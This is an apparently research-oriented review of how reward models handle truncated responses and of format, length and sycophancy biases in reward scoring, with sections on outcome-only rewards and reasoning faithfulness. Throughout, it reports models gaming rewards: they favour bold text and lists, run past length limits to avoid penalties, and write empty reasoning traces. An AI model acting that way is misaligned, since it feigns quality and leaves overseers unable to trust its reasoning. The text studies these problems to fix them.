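When developers train models to solve maths or coding problems, they often check the final answer directly instead of using a reward model. A missing EOS token then can't distort a scoring head's output, but a solution that stops before its answer usually gets no reward. If a share p of solutions finish in time and a share a of those are right, the average reward is p × a. With a = 0.7, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the average from 0.42 to 0.63, even if the model got no better at maths.

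*DAPO* (2025), an open system for this kind of training, treats the penalty as noise because it can punish sound reasoning just for being long. It proposes leaving truncated solutions out of the update (overlong filtering) or making the penalty grow gradually with length over a set interval (soft overlong punishment).

Masking creates a new incentive, though. A wrong answer counts against the model but an unfinished solution doesn't, so the model can do well by finishing when it is likely to be right and otherwise running past the limit.

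Experiments with these remedies have produced conflicting results. *VL Norm* (2025) tried both with a three-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, and neither helped. Filtering led to the longest responses and soft punishment to the shortest. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, copied an earlier project's rule of masking truncated runs and saw the reward decline until training collapsed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), masking stalled a run because many good solutions were long, so most of the batch was discarded and too few attempts at each problem were left to compare. Raising the length limit solved this.

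*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trains coding models by masking only a proportion of the truncated responses, excluding any that are incorrect or stuck in a loop. It detects loops by comparing the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. Training was more stable than when masking all truncated responses or none, and the final performance was higher.

Other projects deliberately reward shorter reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer within a length threshold and 0 to everything else. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), the reward ignored how a response ended, and the model appended endless garbled text after its answers. Responses kept getting longer while the reward stayed flat. Giving credit only to responses that ended with an EOS token prevented this.

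The right treatment therefore seems to depend on why responses run long. A penalty makes sense if they ramble, but if their reasoning is long and sound, a higher limit is probably better than a penalty or a mask.

### Training the score at every token

Instead of replacing the score of an unfinished response, one can train the reward model so that its earlier outputs mean something. Nikulkov does this with a method called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM). Let r_k be the output at token k and r_K the output at the final token. TCRM adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

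Lookahead: L_LA = Σ_k (r_k − sg[r_K])², summed over every token before the last

Smoothness: L_sm = Σ_k (r_(k−1) − sg[r_k])², summed over every neighbouring pair of tokens

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", which makes the training software treat the number in brackets as a fixed target, so earlier outputs move towards later ones and not the other way round. The main experiments weight the lookahead term by 0.01 and the smoothness term by 0.1.

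The lookahead term teaches the model to output the expected final score. Suppose many responses begin in much the same way, and 60% of them end up with a score of 2 and 40% with −1. The model has to give their shared opening a single number f. The average squared error is

E[(r_K − f)²] = Var(r_K) + (E[r_K] − f)²

The variance doesn't depend on f, so the error is smallest when f equals the mean, which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. Long openings almost never repeat word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

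The smoothness term leads to the same result one token at a time. Just before the final token, the output that minimizes it is the expected final score. One token earlier, the best output is the expected value of that expectation, which is again the expected final score given the text so far. This argument depends on the stop-gradient, because without it the best output would be halfway between the previous output and the expected next one.

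The two terms have the same form as the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods, the two standard ways to train a value function in reinforcement learning. A value function is a model that predicts future reward from the current state.

Nikulkov trained standard and TCRM reward models on 90% of a Skywork preference dataset and tested them on the rest. The table shows the percentage of pairs they ranked correctly when responses were scored at the final token and at the halfway point.

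| Base model | Final, standard | Final, TCRM | Halfway, standard | Halfway, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |

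The larger models' gains at the halfway point fit what Qi and colleagues found with truncated training data. Small models gained much less, with Qwen3 1.7B improving by only about five points. The gains also shrink on unfamiliar data. When Nikulkov trained a Llama-based TCRM on the Skywork data and tested it on HH-RLHF, halfway accuracy was 58.0%, but final accuracy was also low, at 62.6%.

Giving the extra terms too much weight can lower accuracy. With the lookahead term alone, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 lowered the Llama model's final accuracy from 92.7% to 72.8%. Nikulkov writes that the stop-gradient helps protect final accuracy, but in the published figures the same model did better without it, reaching 83.8% at a weight of 1. Perhaps the labels of two tables in the paper were swapped.

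When the Fibonacci response has 10 in place of 8, the standard model's output jumps around from token to token. TCRM's output drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow. In another version, the response gives eleven numbers when the user asked for ten, and the output falls after the tenth.

Training a score at every token is an older idea than TCRM. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers to estimate whether a solution is correct, either once at the end or after each token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, and it was still improving when the other had begun to overfit.

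Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout a solution encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning rather than the right answer, which it might otherwise memorise. If they are correct, training only at the end can itself cause a model to rely too much on endings. But TCRM barely changed final accuracy, so the benefit may not carry over to ordinary preference data, which often has no single answer to memorise.

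### A forecast is not a grade

TCRM's outputs only approximate the expected final score. Nikulkov found that the remaining error correlates positively with the current output, so the final score tends to be even higher when the output is high and even lower when it is low.

Some error remains even just before the end, because the score often jumps at the EOS token. Nikulkov argues that this is reasonable because the response could still add something right or wrong until that token appears. The EOS token therefore carries information, and a jump there isn't necessarily a flaw in the reward model.

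For the same reason, TCRM doesn't solve the problem of scoring a response that a length limit has permanently cut off. Its output at the cut estimates the score the response would get with a typical continuation, but this response won't continue. Suppose a cake recipe stops before the baking time. TCRM might predict a high final score because the first half is excellent, but the user wouldn't know how long to bake the cake. Scoring the recipe as it stands would require an EOS token at the cut and, ideally, training examples that stop too early. Otherwise, a constant penalty is still the simplest option.

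Forecasts are also of limited use for finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, a test of locating the first wrong step in a maths solution, a TCRM model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.9 out of 100 after training on maths solutions with labels only for the final answer. The best earlier model of this type scored 43.2. When trained on the Skywork preference data instead, TCRM scored 23.7. The best process reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3, and a version with seven billion scored 73.5, so labels for individual steps seem to matter much more than size.

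Results on complete responses were mixed. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, TCRM raised the overall score from 47.4 to 53.2 with Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 72.2 to 71.1 with Qwen3 14B. Nikulkov also used TCRM in PPO, where one frozen model can both score responses and serve as the value function. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. In a separate comparison, with a small trainable add-on for the value function, a judge preferred the resulting chatbot in 33.7% of cases and one from standard training in 34.3%. All these experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long chain of reasoning needs.

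### Whether ordinary partial scores are useful

Search methods often score unfinished text with ordinary reward models that were not trained for it. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested how well this works on HH-RLHF by cutting both responses in each pair to the same number of tokens and checking whether the preferred one still scored higher. It did in 57% of pairs when the responses were cut to five tokens, and in 60% when they were cut to 50. The first figure is not surprising, because five tokens are seldom enough to tell which response is better, but the small improvement by 50 tokens is less encouraging.

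Xie and colleagues want reward models to have a property they call score consistency. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, every opening of the first should score at least as high as the opening of the same length from the second. They prove that if a reward model has this property, a search that always keeps the best-scoring opening will find the best response.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. Suppose openings A and B can each lead to a good or a bad response. The good continuation of A beats the bad continuation of B, so A must score at least as high as B. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that B must score at least as high as A, so their scores must be equal, even if A leads to a good response 90% of the time and B only 10%. An expected final score, which TCRM is meant to produce, would distinguish them.

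Xie and colleagues use a less strict method in practice. They cut preference pairs at random points and train on the shortened pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They check each shortened pair with a second reward model and drop it if that model prefers the opening of the rejected response. They give more weight to pairs on which the second model has a clear preference.

This improved searches that score partial text. In a search that builds responses chunk by chunk with Llama-3.2-3B, the share of responses that won or tied against the unguided model's rose from 68.0% to 74.3%. The effect on complete responses was less clear. Across four best-of-N comparisons, the win-or-tie rate rose in three and fell in one, while the average reward fell in all four.

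In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), Quamar, Areeb and colleagues are more optimistic about scoring partial responses with reward models that weren't trained to do so. They split responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts into four blocks and found that the score after each block correlated with the final score, and that the correlation grew with each block. Some of this increase is automatic, because later cuts include more of the text that determines the final score.

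Their reward model also differs from those in most research on last-token pooling. It is a small DeBERTa model, which reads text in both directions and takes its score from a marker at the beginning. Its head still reads that same marker when the response is cut short, which may be one reason its partial scores remain reliable.

The partial scores were good enough to guide a search. For each block, Quamar and colleagues drew several candidates, more for early blocks than for late ones, and kept the highest-scoring one. With Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, the result beat an unguided response 78.0% of the time. Best-of-30 sampling, which uses the same amount of computation but scores only complete responses, did so 68.7% of the time.

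### Removing half of a solution

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed either the first half or the last half of the steps from solutions to maths problems, then measured how far the score moved, up or down. Removing the last half often moved the score more than removing the first half. Keeping only the final answer moved it most, and removing the question moved it least.

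This result may not show that endings count for more, because removing the last half of a solution also removes the answer, while removing the first half leaves it in place. A careful human grader would also react more strongly to a solution with no answer. Three of the four reward models in the study are process reward models, which Xu and colleagues scored at the last remaining step. These models learn to score intermediate steps, so the missing EOS token shouldn't affect them as it would an ordinary reward model.

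A large change in score doesn't always change which response ranks first, so Xu and colleagues also ran best-of-N selection. The reward model scored the shortened solutions, and the researchers checked whether the full version of the highest-scoring one was correct. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over four maths benchmarks with eight candidates per problem.

| Reward model | Type | No selection | Full solution | First half removed | Last half removed |
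|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Process | 64.4 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| Skywork 7B | Process | 64.4 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 |

Losing the last half hurt more than losing the first half with all three process reward models, and it eliminated the benefit of selection with the two Skywork models. Losing the first half was slightly worse with the outcome reward model, which is the closest to the models in this debate.

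The differences are small and not very stable. With four candidates instead of eight, losing the last half was never worse than losing the first half for any of the models. With 16 candidates, which Xu and colleagues tried only with the Skywork models, losing the last half was worse again. (The paper prints an average of 64.5% for the 7B model in that case, but its four benchmark scores average 65.5%.)

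Removing the last half of each solution hid every final answer from the outcome reward model, but choosing solutions with it still raised accuracy from 24.8% to 32.6%, about three quarters of the gain it achieved with full solutions. The early steps must contain a good deal of information about whether the answer will be right, and this reward model can use it without the ending.

A fairer test of position would remove equally important steps from the beginning of the working in one version and from the end in the other, while keeping the final answer and the same end marker in both.

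### Responses that run on too long

Generative judges don't depend on the state at an EOS token, but they can still misjudge truncated text. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade the output of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. GPT-6.1 Sol rated truncated responses slightly more complete than untruncated ones (0.807 against 0.781 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the other four judges rated them less complete. DeShong and colleagues count this as a failure by GPT-6.1 Sol, since cutting a response short should not make it more complete.

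The result is less strange than it sounds, because nearly all of the truncated responses contained the coach's feedback followed by repeated, unrelated or made-up text up to the limit of 1,536 tokens. The limit mostly cut off this extra text and not the feedback, so a judge could reasonably find the important clinical points present. The difference of 0.026 is also tiny, and only 35 responses were truncated, against 365 that were not.

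GPT-6.1 Sol scored the truncated responses lower than the rest, both for relevance (0.479 versus 0.988) and for following instructions (0.714 versus 0.991). Granite-4.2-30B, another of the judges, scored them barely lower for relevance (0.979 versus 0.992), even though they ended in unrelated text.

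## Formatting, length and closing phrases as ways to a higher score

A chatbot in training can often raise its reward more easily by adding bold text or more words than by giving better answers. Formatting and length are the cues researchers have studied most, and both run through the whole response. If reward models scored responses mainly by their endings, a good closing line would instead be the easiest way to raise the reward.

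### How a few hundred pairs can create a format bias

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took 200 chatbot responses with a particular feature, such as bold text, and made a second version of each with the feature removed and the content unchanged. They did this for each feature they tested. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of four judges chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A judge that ignored the feature would choose that version about half the time.

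| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening like "Sure, here are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model used as a generative judge, and three open reward models based on Llama 3 8B. All four strongly favoured bold text. Otherwise the reward models often disagreed, and two of them heavily penalised emojis, so they don't simply reward decoration.

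OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data meant to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger. It also clearly penalizes "Sure, here are", which FsfairX mildly favors. The two models have the same architecture, so the further training must have caused these differences.

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to make a reward model favor bold text or lists. They removed every response with the feature from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the feature and the rejected one was the same text without it. A reward model trained without the added pairs chose bold text 57.5% of the time. That rate rose to 66% when the added pairs made up 0.35% of the data, and to 88% at 0.7%. For lists, the rate rose from 51% to 71.5% at 0.14% and to 77.5%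 at 0.7%. The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

The formula from Razin and colleagues suggests why so few pairs are enough. The head learns from the difference between the two final states in each pair. In the added pairs, this difference reflects almost nothing but the feature, while ordinary pairs differ in many ways that partly cancel out. Because the feature was deleted from the rest of the data, no other pairs counteract the effect of the added ones.

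Zhang and colleagues also conclude that deleting the feature doesn't fully remove the bias, because the model without added pairs still scored 57.5% for bold. This evidence is weak, since the standard error with 200 pairs is about 3.5 points. The drawbacks of deletion are clearer. Removing all responses with bold text or lists discarded 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 71.4% to 64.4%.

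They had more success with a reward model that splits its score into a quality part and a format part. An extra loss term pushes the correlation between the quality part and the amount of formatting towards zero, so developers can discard the format part after training. The model chose bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53% of the time, and its accuracy on hard chat questions was 72.8%.

### How selection and training amplify the bias

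Best-of-N sampling amplifies a reward model's small preference for certain formatting. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs to choose among responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect. The next table shows results for a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text at first. One round of DPO uses a fixed set of the model's responses, while repeated DPO has the reward model score fresh responses in each round. The last column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

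| Training | Responses with bold (%) | Responses with lists (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 |

The formatting increased most when the chatbot could keep producing new responses for the reward model to score. The win rate rose at the same time, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen steady progress. The added pairs may not explain all of the increase, because in a separate DPO experiment even the reward model without those pairs made bold text and lists more common.

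### Format bias without a format difference

A reward model can also learn a format bias from pairs in which both responses have the same format. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. They argue that in practice the model may associate this constant with the format that usually follows such a prompt.

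Suppose the training data contain papers for prompts that request papers and short briefs for prompts that request briefs. The reward model could add two points to every paper's score without increasing the loss. During reinforcement learning, a chatbot might then answer a request for a brief with a paper and get the extra two points.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a response written as a technology article higher (−3.01) than an actual advertisement (−3.15). Wang and colleagues added a second linear head that uses the state at the last token of the prompt to predict the average score for that prompt. A new loss term keeps the response scores close to this prediction, and they subtract the prediction from the scores before reinforcement learning. With this method, the advertisement scored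 higher, at −4.19 against −5.76 for the article.

Because of the causal mask, the state at the end of the prompt is the same for every response, so the method subtracts the same number from both scores, and the subtraction can't change their order. Any improvement in the ranking must come from training with the extra loss term. The bias comes from what the loss and the data leave undetermined, and it could arise with any pooling rule.

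### Biases in newer reward models

Better training data have not solved these problems. Fein and colleagues tested four reward models that score near the top of RewardBench 2 and an older one based on DeBERTa. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one in their test with padded maths answers. The last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

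| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% for padded answers mostly reflects a preference for length. The newer models' developers had tried to remove that preference and seem to have overcorrected.

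The models also penalised hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. When both answers were wrong, a good reward model should score the hedged one higher, but on maths questions the Skywork Llama model did so only 0.7% of the time.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They used only questions that each reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

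They also found that reward models score some language models' writing styles higher than others. They measured how typical a response was of one language model by comparing its probability under that model with its median probability under nine others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

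Results on order bias provide a useful check on the pooling argument. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions through positions A to D. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from about 1 to 28 points, depending on the model and dataset (the paper's summary gives 2% to 28%). In a second version, they put the options in a sentence in the user's message and used just the correct answer as the response. Moving that answer from last to first in the sentence changed accuracy by as much as 37 points for DeBERTa and 24 for the Skywork Llama model.

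DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the four decoder-only models favoured the first option over the last. The opposite pattern would be expected if reading the last token generally favoured late text. But the options were part of the prompt, so this doesn't measure sensitivity to the end of a response.

### Removing a direction from the last state

Fein and colleagues' repair leaves last-token pooling in place. They collect two sets of responses that differ in one respect, such as padded and concise correct answers, and average the final state over each set. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length one, is a direction p that represents padding. They then remove that direction from the final state of any new response:

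h' = h − α(p · h)p

where α is the strength of the removal, normally 1. Suppose the final state has just two numbers, one for length and one for quality, and the head's weights are 2 and 1. A long, mediocre response with state (3, 1) scores 7, and a short, good one with state (1, 2) scores 4. Removing the length direction leaves scores of 1 and 2, so the better response wins.

The repair for length brought accuracy on padded answers closer to accuracy on concise ones in all five models, and accuracy on concise answers barely changed except in DeBERTa. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The repair for hedging reduced the average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

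The length repair helped less with selecting responses. In best-of-64 sampling on maths problems, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The average over the four newer models did not improve. Their scores already had almost no correlation with length on this task, so there was little to repair.

The method failed for sycophancy. With the Skywork Qwen3 8B model on one dataset, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But among questions the model had originally got wrong, the share where a correct suggestion helped also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. With the AllenAI model on maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, and the direction that represents agreement seems to carry useful information as well as the bias.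 Fein and colleagues also think that removing a single direction can't eliminate the preference for particular models' styles, because that preference depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content.

### Changing neurons instead

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) use a method called CIRM to change neuron activity inside the reward model. They take 500 examples from RewardBench, record how active each neuron is at the last token, and correlate this activity with five features of the text: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. They then fix each of the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at its median activity, whatever the response contains.

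On RM-Bench, where stylish responses are right on Easy and wrong on Hard, CIRM changed little (accuracy in percent):

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM 2B | CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| GRM 2B | Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM 2B | Length regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
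| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the length regression estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts the estimate. Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM's lack of trade-offs as an advantage, but CIRM had hardly any effect on FsfairX. When FsfairX chose responses for training data, the preferred response was the longer one in 63.2% of pairs without CIRM and 63.4% with it. CIRM altered only 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons, compared with 1.7% of GRM's.

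The chatbots trained on these choices did improve. Adding CIRM to GRM raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%, and adding it to FsfairX raised the rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. With the simple length penalty, the rate reached about 44% for both reward models, but the ordinary win rate was lower.

The neurons that Shinoda and colleagues found were mostly in early layers. Since the last token is normally the same in every finished response, their location suggests that surface features of the whole response reach the last position early in the network. But longer responses also tend to contain more bold text and paragraph breaks, so some of the neurons may track length.

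### Editing the reward head

*BiasReducer* changes only the weights of the linear head. This is closer to the repair by Fein and colleagues than it looks, because removing a direction from the state gives the same score as removing it from the weights:

w · (h − α(p · h)p) = (w − α(w · p)p) · h

*BiasReducer* uses essentially the formula on the right, but finds the direction and the strength differently. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

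The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the final states of preferred and rejected responses, and assigns one of its features to each attribute. It trains these features to represent their attributes using rewrites that deliberately make a response longer or more confident, and measurements such as word counts. The direction for an attribute is the covariance between its feature and the final state over about 54,000 training pairs. The method then picks the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on separate validation pairs by more than a set amount.

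For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It needs no labels for this step. One version applies the top edit and another combines several. Average accuracy over five reward models was as follows, in percent:

| Benchmark | Original | Further training | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
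| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

"Further training" means fine-tuning the reward model on extra preference pairs designed to counter bias. The edits did better on average than this training and used far fewer resources.

These benchmarks overstate the benefit of any method that penalises style, though. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. RM-Bench Hard is similarly biased, and the length regression above raised FsfairX's accuracy there to 80.1% while greatly reducing it on Easy. The limit on lost validation accuracy offers some protection against this.

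Training chatbots on the edited reward gave more reassuring results. Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 285 words, compared with 331 under the original reward, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. With Llama-3.2-3B, quality was almost unchanged (4.01 against 4.02), and responses were shorter and less sycophantic.

### What the repairs imply about the cause

All of these fixes keep the last-token score, so developers don't have to change the pooling rule to reduce format and length bias. Changing the rule is also less reliable, since mean pooling helped on RM-Bench Hard with two base models and hurt with a third.

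A successful repair doesn't show what caused the bias. The head might put too much weight on length because of the preference data, or because the last state represents length more clearly than quality, and the same edit could help in both cases. The experiment with added pairs is better evidence that data cause format bias, because it changed the data and kept the architecture fixed.

The repairs show that the last state contains information about more than the response's ending. In the four newer models, a linear classifier using only that state could distinguish padded answers from concise ones almost perfectly. It could also usually detect whether an answer began with a hedge, although those answers were only one sentence long.

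One could use the same approach to study ending sensitivity. Editing the head can only reweight information already in the last state. If a classifier could detect early errors from that state as accurately as late ones, the head would be weighting them wrongly, and an edit might fix it. If the state contained almost no information about early errors, editing the head would not help, and the model would need different pooling or further training of the layers below.

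### Openings and closings

The evidence on opening phrases is mixed. "Sure, here are" helped with FsfairX and hurt with OffsetBias and ArmoRM. A hedge at the start of an answer had a much larger and more consistent effect, which shows that an opening can strongly affect the score even when the model computes it from the last token. But a hedge also changes what the answer claims, and in such a short response the opening is only a few words from the end.

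Another experiment by Fein and colleagues comes closest to testing closing phrases. They added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" after each correct answer and checked which label earned the highest score. Ideally, the high label would score best on questions where the reward model can identify the correct answer, and the low label would score best elsewhere. In fact, the highest-scoring label had little relation to the model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.35.

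Removing the directions for the three labels raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork Qwen3 8B model. In the Skywork Llama model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the labels' effect partly reflected real knowledge. Removing half as much left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. Fein and colleagues didn't try putting the label before the answer, so the results don't show whether the label's position mattered.

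None of these experiments isolates the effect of a closing phrase in a reward model with last-token pooling. They don't test summaries, offers of further help or remarks such as "This answer covers everything you need". The added clause about quantum mechanics in RM-Bench also changed the length of the response, and the comparison of appended and integrated material used a checklist instead of a scoring head.

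Developers can tell a generative judge not to give credit for such phrases. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge not to reward length, headings, confident wording or stylistic polish by themselves. Extra content should raise a score only if it is correct, relevant and not redundant, among other conditions, so a summary that just repeats the answer would earn no credit. However, a judge may not follow its instructions perfectly, and this approach isn't available for ordinary reward models, which don't take instructions.

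A direct test would put a sentence of self-praise at the start or the end of the same response, and compare it with a neutral sentence of equal length in the same place. The extra effect of the closing position is then

(c_end − n_end) − (c_start − n_start)

where c is the score with self-praise and n is the score with the neutral sentence. If self-praise raised the score by 0.4 at the end and by 0.1 at the start, the difference would be 0.3. An offer of further help would sound odd at the start, so for that it would be better to keep the phrase at the end and compare reward models that differ only in how they pool.

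## Rewarding long reasoning by its end or by its steps

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, although the method is invalid. A program that compares final answers with known ones would give this solution full marks. A learned reward model that gave too much weight to endings might do the same, but for a different reason. The program has no hidden states to pool and ignores the working by design, whereas ignoring it is a defect in a learned model that is supposed to judge the whole solution.

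An outcome reward model falls between the two. Developers train it on whether final answers are right, but it has to estimate this without access to the correct answer, and it can use any part of the solution to do so. The one that Xu and colleagues tested kept about three quarters of its benefit when the final answers were hidden from it.

### The case for checking only the answer

According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the prominent published recipes for training reasoning models mainly reward the outcome. This is attractive because checking a response against a known answer is hard to game. Bold text or a confident closing line doesn't make a wrong number correct. Learned judges are less dependable, since most classifiers picked the right one of two long maths solutions only about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the best generative judge.

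Steps are also harder to grade than answers. *InftyThink+* (2026), which trains models to reason at great length, computes one reward from the final outcome and gives it to every output along the way. It avoids step labels because they are often noisy and hard to define for long reasoning. An optional efficiency reward is multiplied by the reward for the answer, so a quick wrong answer gets no reward.

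As in RLHF, the whole solution shares the reward, so getting 1/4 makes every part of the solution more likely, including the crossing out.

Answer checks only work on problems with known answers, and they give no reward to sound reasoning that a length limit cuts off before the answer. They can also accept bad text. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that long, highly repetitive solutions sometimes passed the check, and that these caused training to collapse within five updates.

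### What answer-only rewards do to the reasoning

Rewarding a model only for its answer does not directly encourage it to write reasoning that it uses or that others can follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of each property.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gave originally. If p_T is the probability after all T tokens of reasoning, then

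CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (here, the chances of giving or not giving that answer). If the probability is 0.95 before the reasoning starts and stays there, CIR is 0. If it stays at 0.10 until the last few tokens and then jumps to 0.95, CIR is about 0.43.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can skip steps and still pass.

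Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and short exercises, and rewarded only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to reason. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B's reasoning on a logic puzzle called futoshiki ended up as the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

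The researchers then trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were about five points less accurate on average than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. So the models apparently didn't need to reason on the tasks where their reasoning became empty.

Empty reasoning is still a problem for anyone who reads it to check on a model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) argues that the trace (the written reasoning before the answer) lets a reader see whether a model worked its answer out or happened to get it right. If CIR is close to zero, readers can't rely on the trace for this.

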